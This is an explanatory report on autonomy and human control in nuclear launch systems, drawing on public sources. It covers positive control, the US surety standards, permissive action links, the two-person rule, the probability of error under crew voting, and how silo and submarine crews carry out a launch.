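# Autonomy and human control in nuclear launch platforms and delivery vehicles

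## How a nuclear strike is ordered, launched and delivered

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and in all of them people and machines share the work of a nuclear strike. People choose targets, judge warnings, give the order and operate the launch equipment. Machines detect incoming missiles, carry messages and steer the weapon after launch. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, observed that nuclear-armed states have historically limited automation on the submarines, aircraft and ground sites that launch nuclear weapons. The aim was to keep humans in "positive control" of targeting and starting a strike, which roughly means that weapons launch when, and only when, an authorised person orders it.

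The American system is the best documented, and outsiders can describe it almost minute by minute. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia and the United States as each running a vast Cold War network under a single decision-maker, China as running a simpler and newer one, and India and Pakistan as placing nuclear decisions under councils led by their prime ministers. In all of these countries, the leader seems to give an order that a chain of people passes down. No known arrangement gives a leader a literal button that ignites missile engines, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review.

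### Launch platforms and delivery vehicles

A launch platform launches or releases a nuclear weapon. It can be a submarine, an aircraft, a silo with its control centre, or a mobile launcher, which is a heavy vehicle that carries a missile, raises it upright and fires it. A delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb, torpedo or drone that carries the warhead to its target and is not meant to come back. Horowitz and colleagues make this distinction, under which a bomber is a platform and the cruise missile it carries is a delivery vehicle. Usage varies, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* counts aeroplanes as delivery vehicles.

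The distinction between platforms and delivery vehicles matters because a platform can go on patrol and return, while a missile makes only one flight. The Department of War's *Importance of the Nuclear Triad* (a secondary title the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025) reports that Ohio-class submarines spend an average of 77 days at sea, then 35 in port, with two crews taking turns. Throughout those 77 days, the submarine can carry nuclear missiles without an order to fire them. A machine in charge of a submarine or bomber would therefore have custody of nuclear weapons for long periods when nobody had decided to use them, whereas a machine that steers a missile normally takes over after that decision. The distinction is less clear for a few delivery vehicles that might be able to loiter before anyone authorises a strike, but ordinary missiles and bombs cannot do this.

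### From warning to detonation

Military planners choose targets first, often long before any crisis. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, describes the process. Military staffs nominate, vet and select sites in adversary countries. Analysts use engineering models to estimate how well each structure would withstand a nuclear explosion. Planners then fix an aim point, the "desired ground zero", and match a weapon to it. Computers do much of the calculation, but people decide what goes on the target list and keep it current. For example, Greg Weaver, a former official on the military's Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, that if Russia dismantled some missile silos under an arms control agreement, planners would remove them from the plan. The result is a book of ready-made strike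 options that stays near the president at all times.

In the case that the system's designers had most in mind, the next stage is warning of an attack. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of rocket engines almost as soon as a missile lifts off. Ground stations relay their data to NORAD, the warning command that the United States runs jointly with Canada; to Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and to the command centre at the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can then pick up an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in mid-flight, around ten minutes after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the system uses both infrared and radar because they rely on different physical principles, so a fault or natural event that produces a false reading in one is less likely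 to produce it in the other.

Machines do nearly all of the detecting, but people have to decide whether to believe a warning. Staff confirm what their displays show by talking to the sensor sites. The assessment that reaches the president combines the sensor data with the NORAD commander's judgment of whether the data is valid. Weaver thinks confidence in a warning can be very high, but that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

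Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. As a warning grows more serious, the officers on duty bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president at once. Advisers describe the situation and the options, and the president can choose a prepared option, ask for a new one, or do nothing for the moment. Knight-Boyle reports that Strategic Command can assemble a new option with a few weapons fairly quickly, but could not build one with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives during a crisis. Machines play no part in the choice itself, but almost all of the president's information about the attack comes through them.

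A strike could also begin with the president raising the question, rather than with a warning, for instance in a regional war that was going badly. The pace would then be quite different. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders might have only minutes in some scenarios and days or weeks in others.

After choosing a plan, the president reads a code from a card, known as the "biscuit", to the command centre to prove who is speaking. This code does not arm or launch anything, despite the popular phrase "the nuclear codes". Officers then turn the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. They could send it about a minute after the president has spoken, and it would reach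 launch crews within seconds.

The crews check the message against codes kept in a locked safe, and if they match, the crews carry out the launch steps, which no one can complete alone. At an ICBM control centre, the crew enters the number of the strike plan, and a computer assigns the missiles their targets. In peacetime, US missiles reportedly point at the open ocean. Silo missiles could launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. If a control centre loses contact with its missiles, the crew of an E-6B aircraft can take over and launch them from the air.

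After launch, the missile steers itself without human input. It uses inertial guidance, in which onboard instruments measure every acceleration and a computer calculates the missile's position from those measurements. A Minuteman III, the American silo missile, reaches about 15,000 miles per hour by the time its engines burn out and climbs to about 700 miles. The warhead then falls towards the aim point planners chose and explodes, ideally at the height they intended. According to Knight-Boyle, no one can recall or disarm a ballistic missile once it has left its silo or submarine.

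### Where a strike begins

Strike initiation is the act after which a nuclear weapon will reach its target and explode unless something stops it. For a missile in a silo or on a submarine, this act is the launch.

A bomber's crew can still change the outcome of a strike when they are near the target, whereas the last people who can do so for a Minuteman missile are underground in the northern United States, half an hour's missile flight away. A bomber that takes off with nuclear weapons may fly for many hours (Horowitz and colleagues put the longest missions of the B-2, an American stealth bomber, at 40 hours), and its commanders can call it back during the flight out. The strike begins only when the crew releases a bomb or a cruise missile.

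The phrase "unless something stops it" covers breakdowns and enemy defences, and US planners put numbers on both. The Department of Defense handbook gives this formula for the chance that a weapon arrives and detonates in its target area:

probability of arrival = reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability of penetrating defences

Prelaunch survivability is the chance that a weapon survives an enemy attack before it is fired. After launch, the chance of arrival depends only on the missile's reliability and its chance of getting through defences. If these were 0.9 and 0.95 (invented figures), the chance of arrival would be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. Planners multiply the probability of arrival by the probability of sufficient damage to get damage expectancy. Neither calculation includes the chance of a change of mind, because no one can act on one after launch.

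### Thirty minutes, and the option to wait

The time available for human decisions depends on how long missiles take to arrive. In *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, the Congressional Research Service says a long-range missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine closer to the coast in perhaps half that. After subtracting the time for detection, conferences and the mechanics of launching, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

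This deadline applies only to the option called launch under attack, which means firing before most of the incoming warheads have exploded. The near-synonym "launch on warning" emphasizes that sensor reports are the only evidence of an attack at that moment. The option exists because silos cannot move. The United States keeps 400 Minuteman missiles in them, and a large attack could destroy many of those missiles in the ground. Such an attack could also damage the command network that carries the president's orders, which the Congressional Research Service treats as the more important danger.

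The alternative is to wait and "ride out" the attack. This is a viable option for a country with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States relies mainly on its 14 Ohio-class submarines for this capability because they would be extremely hard for an attacker to locate. Each carries up to 20 missiles. When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, neither can escape devastating retaliation by striking first, a condition strategists call mutually assured destruction.

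Analysts disagree about how much the ten minutes would pressure a president. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, argue that American policy pushes a president towards launching under attack, since the silo missiles may otherwise be lost. Defenders of the policy reply that a president does not have to use the option. The Department of Defense's *The Importance of the Nuclear Triad* (2020) says it is misleading to describe ICBMs as on "hair trigger" alert. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. She also describes a compromise, "decide under attack", in which the president would choose to retaliate at once but order the military to carry it out later. She doubts that the military would adopt it.

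The defenders have the stronger case on the narrow point. In the United States, the silo missiles can wait only ten minutes, but the submarines can wait much longer if an order can still reach them. A country with few missiles and no reliable submarines would risk losing its whole arsenal if it waited past the deadline. Horowitz and colleagues expect such countries to be the most willing to accept risky kinds of automation.

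### Automation, autonomy and the loop

An automated machine follows rules written in advance, while an autonomous one chooses what to do in situations nobody spelled out. The difference is one of degree, and many writers ignore it. Horowitz and colleagues mostly use both words for systems that run on fixed if-then rules. They note that such systems have worked for decades in airliner autopilots and nuclear power plants, where conditions are fairly predictable, but often perform badly in new kinds of situations because they can only follow their rules.

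Missile guidance is automation in this sense, because the computer makes many corrections in flight, all to reach a destination that a person set. Russian missiles launched without a flight plan reportedly revert to their wartime targets in the United States. Such a missile could head for a city or a base that nobody had picked that day, but a planner would still have picked it earlier. A weapon that searched an area and selected its own target from whatever it found there would be autonomous.

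A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. With a human *out* of the loop, no person is involved. These labels fit single steps better than whole weapons, because one ICBM strike involves more than one of them. The president and the launch crew are in the loop because the missile isn't launched until they act, but everyone is out of the loop during its flight. The term "in the loop" also doesn't indicate how good the person's information is, and it still applies to a leader who approves a strike based on a fully automated warning system.

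Nuclear-armed states have reserved for people the decisions to start a strike and choose its target, but they have long let machines control live nuclear warheads in flight. The first Minuteman missiles, which entered service in the early 1960s, carried no crew and used inertial guidance to reach their targets. Every ballistic missile since, on land or at sea, has also flown without a crew and steered itself, and governments have built their deterrents on these missiles. An ICBM flies with a live warhead for about half an hour under machine control. With any ballistic missile, people have started the strike and chosen the target before the engines ignite.

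## What "positive control" means

American officials often use the phrase "positive control" but seldom define it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the instruction that governs all US nuclear weapons in military custody, has a glossary of more than thirty terms. The glossary has no entry for positive control and uses the phrase only in the entry for "unauthorized access". American nuclear specialists have no universally accepted definition of "surety", the US term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the department's nuclear handbook.

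Most of the meaning of "positive control" comes from the neighbouring entries. In the 2024 instruction, "control" covers the measures that direct nuclear forces and guard against unauthorised use, as well as keeping or regaining physical possession of the weapons. The handbook adds that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. Taken together, these entries describe positive control as an arrangement in which armed forces use nuclear weapons only after deliberate, authorised human action, and do use them once someone takes that action. This excludes accidental use and use by a rogue officer or a thief.

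The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) specifies that the requirement for positive control stays the same at high alert and in wartime. Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020), a commander may depart from a safety rule in an emergency, but may not use a nuclear weapon before receiving an authentic order.

The official texts mostly take the "human" part for granted. The most literal requirement for human input is inside the warhead. Modern US safety requirements, as the Department of Defense handbook describes them, call for two "stronglinks" in each warhead, switches that keep electrical energy away from the firing circuits until each receives its own distinctive signal. A person has to enter one signal, which represents human intent, because the weapon cannot store it. The other often comes from sensors that detect whether the warhead is moving as it would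 in a real flight. Designers choose signal patterns that lightning or static electricity would almost never produce.

### Always and never

Insiders call the double demand on nuclear weapons the "always/never rule". Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, made it a central problem in the study of nuclear command and distinguished two kinds of control within it. Narang (2019) uses the same distinction in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications). In this usage, positive control is only the "always" half, meaning that the people who hold the weapons can use them when their leaders want. Negative control is the "never" half, the locks, codes and procedures that stop or delay those people from using the weapons.

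The American military uses "positive control" more broadly, to cover both halves, and sometimes stresses "never". Under the handbook, for instance, whoever has custody of a weapon must secure it to maintain positive control, which involves guards and fences. A coded lock on a warhead therefore adds to positive control in the Pentagon's language, but to negative control in Feaver's, perhaps at the expense of positive control. The broad sense is more useful for thinking about automation, because a machine can fail at either half, by starting a strike nobody ordered or by not carrying out one the president ordered.

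Measures for one half tend to weaken the other; an extra code, for example, is one more thing that may not arrive. In *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons*, Slocombe (2006), a former US under secretary of defence, lists several ways a proper order could fail to be carried out: an enemy attack stops it from getting through, the release codes fail, the crew doubts that the order is genuine, or the crew refuses. Slocombe weighs these risks against those of accidents and unauthorised use, and any command system has to trade one set against the other.

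The trade-off is hardest when communications fail. In Narang's account, a perfect system would let the highest political authority enable nuclear use at the moment of decision and at no other time. Because an enemy can cut communications, a state has to decide in advance what its forces can do without them. The forces can "fail safe", so that nobody can fire without word from the centre, or "fail deadly", so that the people holding the weapons can use them. Scholars call the first kind of command system assertive and the second delegative.

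Narang now thinks this binary has misled people, himself included. Every nuclear state eventually gives its military the ability to use the weapons, but states do so at different times. Britain does so in peacetime, since its Trident submarines carry everything their crews need to launch. Pakistan and North Korea probably do so early in a crisis because they fear losing contact with their forces later. China seems to wait as long as it can, possibly until after it has absorbed a nuclear attack. These are informed guesses, because states hide such arrangements, but they imply that a country's peacetime controls may be a poor guide to its controls in a crisis.

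The US Air Force calls this tension the "usability paradox" because the weapons must be usable enough to convince an enemy, but not so usable that one person or one broken part could set them off. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in which the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that political leaders had asked US commanders "to do the impossible". He concluded that the commanders did this less well during the Cold War than the public knew, but better than anyone should have expected.

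Engineers have defined "never" numerically for accidental detonations. The handbook limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. For each credible accident, such as a crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million. If 4,000 weapons each just met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance of at least one detonating prematurely in normal conditions over their lifetimes would be about four in a million.

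But these limits apply only until the weapon receives its enabling signals. They cover only how well the hardware resists accidents. The US government publishes no comparable figure for how likely people or computers are to send the signals by mistake.

### The four surety standards and the change of 2024

American policy turns "never" into four standards that every US nuclear weapon system must meet throughout its life. In these standards, pre-arming means setting up a weapon system so that arming, launching or releasing the weapon will begin the sequence leading to a nuclear detonation. Arming means readying the weapon itself to fire. The comparison below paraphrases the standards in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) and in the 2024 version.

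| Subject | 2013 directive | 2024 instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Weapons in accidents or incidents, or that a crew has jettisoned, must not produce a nuclear yield | Same wording |
| Deliberate acts | No deliberate pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority | Same wording |
| Inadvertent acts | No inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing, in normal or credible abnormal environments | Same wording |
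| Security | Ensure adequate security of nuclear weapons | Prevent unauthorised access or actions, by physical or digital means, that may lead to loss of a weapon or to its unauthorised pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing |

Deborah Rosenblum, a senior Pentagon acquisition official, presented the reissue as an overdue update, saying in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had "not substantively changed since they were developed in 1960". But three standards carried over word for word, and only the one on security is new.

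The new wording is still a real change. The duty to provide "adequate security" was open-ended, and a separate policy on guarding weapons set out what it required. The new wording names the outcomes to prevent and covers unauthorised digital actions as well as physical intrusion. The Department of Defense defines "digital means" as logical access to a weapon system's information technology, operational technology and interfaces, including hardware, firmware and software. This matters now, according to the announcement, because the United States is replacing Cold War equipment with digital equipment, which should process information more reliably but may introduce vulnerabilities the old equipment did not have.

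The drafting is a little awkward because the same glossary defines "unauthorized access" as close physical proximity to a weapon. A hacker on another continent would therefore have no "access", so remote interference presumably has to count as an unauthorised "action" instead.

None of the four standards mentions a human being. Read literally, they seem to let a machine arm and launch a weapon if a competent authority has directed it to. The obstacles to this are the human-intent signal, the two-person rule, and national pledges on human control.

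The new security standard may also not be in force yet. The 2024 instruction delays any change to the standards until the Pentagon and the armed services have rewritten the documents that implement them. More than a year later, the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) cited the new instruction alongside the old implementing manual, from January 2014. So US weapons were probably then still being evaluated day to day under the 1960 approach to security.

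### Positive measures and use control

A "positive measure" is anything put in place expressly to keep a weapon safe, secure and under control. It can be a switch, a fence, a checklist or a rule about who may enter a room. The Department of Defense's *The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (1996) describes the assurance such measures give as acceptable, not absolute. Even the word "prevent" in the four standards officially means to minimise the possibility of something.

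The Department of Energy's laboratories and plants design, build and dismantle US warheads. Its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) ranks measures for preventing accidents. Removing a hazard altogether comes first, followed by engineered features, preferably passive ones that work without anything having to switch on. Administrative measures, which depend on people following procedures, are for cases where engineering can't do the job. The US nuclear establishment therefore trusts people least to prevent accidents, but it wants people, not hardware, to decide that a weapon should go off.

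Use control is the group of positive measures aimed at deliberate misuse. The Department of Defense defines it as the measures that allow authorised use and prevent or delay unauthorised use, so it covers both halves of "always/never". Most of the public detail concerns the "never" half, but the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) gives the "always" half equal standing. It requires protection against "denial of authorised use", meaning any unauthorised act that would stop a weapon from working when the president wants it. This includes tampering that only makes a weapon seem broken.

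Two features on some US weapons show how much independence designers have been willing to give a machine. A command disablement system lets a person make a warhead inoperable without a violent reaction. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and destroys them automatically. A machine can therefore disable a nuclear weapon without human involvement, but the human-intent signal exists to prevent a machine from making one usable on its own.

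### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a warhead from being armed until someone enters an authorised code. It is meant to stop a thief, or a unit that has lost touch with its government, from promptly firing a weapon it holds. Governments had earlier tried to prevent unauthorised use through custody alone. Slocombe recounts that political leaders in the first years of the nuclear age distrusted full military control so much that they gave custody of the first weapons to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in the United States and to the KGB, the security service, in the Soviet Union.

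That arrangement did not last, because bomber crews could not quickly get weapons held in a civilian vault. As the armed forces took possession of the weapons, technical locks partly replaced separate custody as a safeguard. US tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, intended for battlefield use and kept near the likely front line, had few negative controls until the United States installed permissive action links there in the 1960s. According to Narang, Washington had accepted the risk because the Soviet threat seemed severe enough to require weapons that troops could use even if the command network failed. Slocombe adds that the United States has encouraged other nuclear-armed states to set up such systems.

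Modern permissive action links allow only a limited number of attempts at the code, but Narang notes that specialists have always regarded the links as a way to delay use rather than prevent it. The delay gives guards time to recover a weapon. The Department of Energy keeps the required delays in a classified attachment.

Long-range US forces (silo missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers) use a related approach, which the handbook calls system coded control. Their crews cannot launch or pre-arm their weapons without the codes in an Emergency Action Message. This is a marked change for submarines, because during the Cold War an American missile submarine's crew could launch even after losing contact with the national leadership, as a British crew still can.

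### Two people, both screened

A code keeps unauthorized people from arming a weapon, but it does little to stop an authorized person whose judgment fails. To guard against that, the US military relies on the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to carry out a critical launch step alone. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes how engineers built the rule into the Titan II, a Cold War silo missile. It would launch only if two keys were turned at the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both.

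The US Air Force's definition requires both members of a two-person team to be certified under the reliability programme, to know the task and the safety and security requirements, and to be able to detect promptly if the other does something wrong. An officer who is present but cannot follow what the first person is doing would not qualify as the second.

Since 2013, the Department of Defense has barred specialists with Sigma 14 access from any two-person team with access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is the category of information about how vulnerable weapons are to deliberate unauthorised detonation. These specialists are highly trusted, but the two-person rule works best when nobody has both that knowledge and access to a weapon.

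Before any of this, a candidate for nuclear duties goes through a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel records, a check of professional qualifications and an interview. An official then decides whether to certify the person as reliable. Supervisors continue to watch for changes in behaviour or judgment, and they remove people who no longer meet the standard. The 2024 instruction requires certification of software and equipment as well as personnel before nuclear operations, but only people can fill the two places in a two-person team.

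### Custody, crews and "meaningful" control

Positive control is easy to confuse with custody, which is responsibility for guarding a weapon, moving it and controlling access to it. NATO's arrangements separate the two. Some allied air forces would deliver American bombs in a war, but American units keep the bombs until then. The 1996 manual describes two chains of orders. NATO commanders give the allied unit its mission, and American commanders authorise the custodians to hand over the weapon and release it for use. The custodians transfer it only when a valid order has come through both chains. Before that, the Americans have custody of the bomb, but nobody on the base has permission to use it.

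A crew's presence is a different matter again. In the early Cold War, American bombers flew on airborne alert with live weapons, and for much of that time, Narang writes, their crews were physically able to deliver them. There were people aboard, but the "never" half of positive control rested largely on their obedience. A Minuteman missile in its silo has the opposite arrangement: nobody is beside it, yet it stays put until a crew in a distant control centre acts on an authentic order. What matters is whether human action and proper authority are both necessary for a strike, wherever the humans happen to sit. (Having people on the spot may have other advantages, such as noticing that something is odd.)

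"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous conventional weapons, and diplomats still have no agreed definition of it. Roughly, it concerns whether the person making the decision understood the situation, had time to think and could realistically have refused. Positive control requires less of the human decision. Suppose a president approves a strike after four minutes' thought because computers have wrongly reported an attack. The order is authentic, the codes match, and the crews do exactly what they should. Positive control has worked perfectly, but it is doubtful that anyone exercised meaningful control, and no lock or code in the US system could have detected the problem.

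### Counting votes

Simple arithmetic shows what adding people achieves. In a launch system that works by votes, each crew votes by sending a launch signal, and the missile launches once enough votes arrive. American silo crews use roughly this kind of scheme. In this example, each vote has, on a given occasion, a 0.001 chance of being cast without a valid order and a 0.05 chance of failing when there is one. Both figures are invented. The 0.05 covers all the problems on Slocombe's list, from broken radios to refusal.

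With a single vote, the system simply inherits those numbers. If there are two votes and the missile needs both, a wrongful launch takes two errors at once:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is a thousand times safer. But now either crew can block a valid order, so the chance of failure nearly doubles:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975

This is the always/never tension in numbers, and it is also the price of a strict two-person rule.

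Now let there be five votes, any two of which are enough. Five crews make ten possible pairs, so the chance of a wrongful launch is about 10 × 0.000001, or 0.00001. A valid order fails only if at least four of the five votes fail:

(5 × 0.95 × 0.05⁴) + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003

Compared with a single vote, this system is about a hundred times less likely to launch wrongly and more than a thousand times less likely to fail to launch when ordered. The tension between "always" and "never" remains, but a state that can afford more crews can do much better on both.

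Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the crews' errors are independent, meaning that one crew's mistake makes another's no more likely. Five copies of one program, all reading the same data, would not meet this condition, because an input that causes an error in one copy would cause it in all of them. The chance of a wrongful launch would return to about 0.001 and the chance of failure to about 0.05, the same as with a single copy.

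Even a small proportion of shared errors makes voting much less reliable. Suppose a tenth of each voter's errors come from a cause that affects all five voters at once, and the rest are independent. The shared errors alone add 0.0001 to the chance of a wrongful launch and 0.005 to the chance of failure.

| Arrangement | Wrongful launch | Failure when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 0.001 | 0.05 |
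| Two votes, both needed | 0.000001 | 0.0975 |
| Five independent votes, any two needed | about 0.00001 | about 0.00003 |
| Five votes, a tenth of errors shared | about 0.00011 | about 0.005 |
| Five copies of one program | about 0.001 | about 0.05 |

Human crews are not fully independent either. They go through the same training and read similar displays, and if an order is authentic but mistaken, every crew should vote for it. The votes guard against the crews' errors, not the president's. But people differ in ways that copies of a program don't. One may be suspicious when another is tired. The Air Force tries to preserve that difference by insisting that each member of a pair be able to catch the other's error, which an officer who simply copied a colleague could not do.

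Nuclear engineers already apply this principle to hardware. For work on nuclear explosives, the Department of Energy requires a second, independent positive measure that would stop an accident if the first failed. Two measures that depend on each other count as one. The two stronglinks in a warhead use different patterns for the same reason.

A designer who wanted five independent programs would have to follow the same rule, using different teams, code and sources of data for each. That would help, but the programs might still share a flawed specification or a component from one supplier. The Department of Energy's 2026 order on use control addresses supply-chain risk by requiring measures against parts whose malicious content could override a weapon's controls.

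## What people do in silos, submarines, bombers and mobile launchers

### Silos and their control centres

American missile silos are normally unstaffed. The two officers who would launch the missile work 24-hour shifts in an underground launch control centre some miles away. In 2007 the Air Force tried 72-hour shifts with three officers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the change saved almost two million miles of driving and cut the fuel bill by nearly half. But it strained training and did not produce the staff savings the Air Force had expected, so the Air Force went back to two-person crews.

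Wiese, an airman at a missile base in Wyoming, describes the launch procedure in *The myth of the big red button*. Once the crew has an authentic order, it enables the missile with a code, a step one officer compared to cocking a pistol. The two officers then cast a launch vote by turning a key and three switches at the same moment. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), this takes both hands of both officers, and they confirm each step of a long checklist aloud. A launch requires two votes, from crews in separate centres.

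Every step up to the second vote needs a person. The remaining steps are automatic, so a crew cannot affect what happens after the key turn.

An officer can refuse to turn the key, but the Air Force treats refusal as a fault and has designed the system to work despite it. If one launch centre tries to block an authorised launch, others can override it. In the earlier example of five crews and two required votes, four crews would have to refuse in order to stop a launch. Wiese reports that the reliability programme screens out people who seem less likely to turn keys when ordered, as well as people who might turn them without an order. The officers in Wiese's article use "positive control" for the "always" half alone, meaning the ability to launch despite any obstacle, and "surety" for the "never" half. That is closer to Feaver's usage than to the Pentagon's.

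The missiles can also launch without any vote from the underground crews. If a crew appears unable to do its job, the control centre's equipment goes into a back-up mode that cuts the crew out of the launch sequence. The missiles still cannot fire on their own in this mode, because they need a valid launch code from outside. The code can come by radio from the E-6B, the command aircraft that can take over from a silent control centre. The launch decision therefore stays with people, though they may be hundreds of miles away in the air. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* was written to correct talk of an American doomsday machine, which a magazine's description of the back-up mode seems to have prompted.

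The Air Force plans to replace Minuteman with a new missile, Sentinel, and to rebuild nearly everything around it. The plan, which senior commanders described to reporters in February 2026, includes 450 new silos, 24 launch centres and three larger command centres, one for each missile wing, with about 5,000 miles of fibre-optic cable between them (*Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring 'More Capability Faster,' Top Commanders Say*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The Minuteman force has 45 launch centres. If the Air Force keeps 400 missiles on alert, the average number per launch centre would rise from about 9 to about 17. If it also keeps two officers in each launch centre, the number on duty at any moment would fall from 90 to 48.

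The magazine's account of the briefing, though, does not give the crew size or mention whether a launch will still require votes from two centres. The two-centre rule matters more for positive control than the number of centres. As long as a second crew in another place had to agree, an officer acting alone would be no closer to launching a missile with 24 crews than with 45. But there would be fewer people to spare if some crews were dead or out of contact, and the Air Force would rely more on its network and aircraft.

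Sentinel's network will also differ from Minuteman's. The Minuteman control system is old and cut off from outside computers, which one codes officer told Wiese his community calls "protection through antiquity". The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* promises an architecture for Sentinel with "built-in adaptability for the digital era". Adaptable equipment is easier to repair and improve, but its owners have to keep proving that nobody else has altered it, which is presumably one reason the Pentagon rewrote its security standard in 2024. The change will be slow, with the first test flight due in 2027, the first operational missiles due in the early 2030s, and some Minutemen staying in service into the 2050s.

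### Submarines

On a missile submarine the crew lives with the weapons for months, and a launch takes many more people than it does in a silo. Mel Lyman, a retired American captain, described the procedure in an article for the Naval Submarine League. The officers compare an authentication value in the launch message with a sealed one kept aboard under two-person control, and the two must match exactly. Before 1997, if everything matched and the message made sense in the circumstances, the captain announced the launch order over the loudspeakers, and the executive officer, who is second in command, made a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. The weapons crew had to hear both before complying. PBS NewsHour reporters watched a shortened drill for three missiles aboard the USS *Pennsylvania* and saw the device used in the last step, the weapons officer's black hand-held trigger,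 which looks like a joystick.

For most of the Cold War, a submarine crew could physically launch its missiles without a code from outside the boat. The Navy argued that a launch was so complicated, and involved so many people, that a coded lock would add nothing. In 1992 a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, recommended adding one. The Navy chose to lock up the captain's key, which is required for launch. Since 1 October 1997 it has kept the key in a safe aboard the boat, and the crew can work out the combination only with a value contained in a genuine launch message.

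Lyman insists that the commission examined the fear of mutinous crews and found it as baseless as it had been during the Cold War. Its reasons for the lock were that the Cold War had ended, so the country could accept slightly slower access to its weapons, and that a captain who received both a matching authentication and a working combination would have two independent signs that the order was real. A captain with fewer doubts is less likely to hesitate, so the lock helps the "always" half of positive control as well as the "never" half. The designers also protected "always" by ensuring that the new step could not lengthen the message or delay the launch, and by giving the safe two locks, either of which will open it, in case one jams.

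They also could not change any equipment that the United States shares with Britain, which buys the same Trident missile. Britain has never added a lock. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who once oversaw the policy, confirms in *United Kingdom* that British submarines have no permissive action links of any kind. Only the prime minister can order a launch. Two people handle the order at every stage on its way to the submarine, where two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate it with two separate sets of codes. When Prime Minister Keir Starmer watched a drill aboard HMS *Vanguard* in March 2025, the crew showed him where the launch key is stored (The Japan Times, 2025).

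After the BBC reported in 2007 that British submarine captains could in theory launch without a code from London, the defence ministry replied that code locks were "not relevant" to Trident because a launch takes a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150 (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007). The US Navy used to make the same argument.

The need for many crew members to take part in a submarine launch is a good safeguard against a captain who goes mad alone. It is a weaker safeguard against a captain who sincerely believes a false order, because most of the 150 crew members never see the message. They hear an announcement and do their jobs. Only the handful of people who handle the codes can judge whether the order is genuine.

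British submarines' missiles have had no targets loaded since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire, which would give a crew time to think. A launch at short notice would be possible only after the prime minister ordered higher readiness and the crew loaded the targets. After that, machines do more and more of the work. The submarine's navigation system gives each missile the boat's exact position, a countdown runs, and gas pushes the missile out of its tube. The missile detects that it has cleared the water and lights its own engine.

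In the public comments under Gower's article, Robert Forsyth gave an unusually frank answer to whether a crew would refuse to fire. He had been second in command of a submarine carrying Polaris, the missile before Trident. He wrote that he and his captain agreed privately not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack, because they did not want to start a nuclear war. Forsyth also argued that the law of armed conflict obliges a captain to judge whether a strike would be lawful, and that a captain on patrol cannot ask the questions needed to do so. Gower replied angrily that the agreement was insubordination that had "left a gaping hole" in British and NATO security, and that officers with such convictions should have resigned.

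Nobody tested the agreement, and the evidence for it is one man's recollection decades later. But neither officer disputes that two people at the top of a submarine's crew could have stopped a launch. No neighbouring crew can outvote them, as one could in a missile field. A submarine crew can therefore refuse a launch order more effectively than a silo crew, which gives its government more reason to worry about refusal.

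### Out of contact

Communication with a missile submarine is mostly one-way, because a transmission from the boat could give away its position. Gower writes that Britain could not tolerate a command system that relied on replies from the submarine. A prime minister who sent a launch order would receive no acknowledgement and could not count on a cancelling message arriving before the missiles left. Officials would therefore advise waiting until the last safe moment to send the order. The captain, in turn, cannot ask London to confirm that the order is intended.

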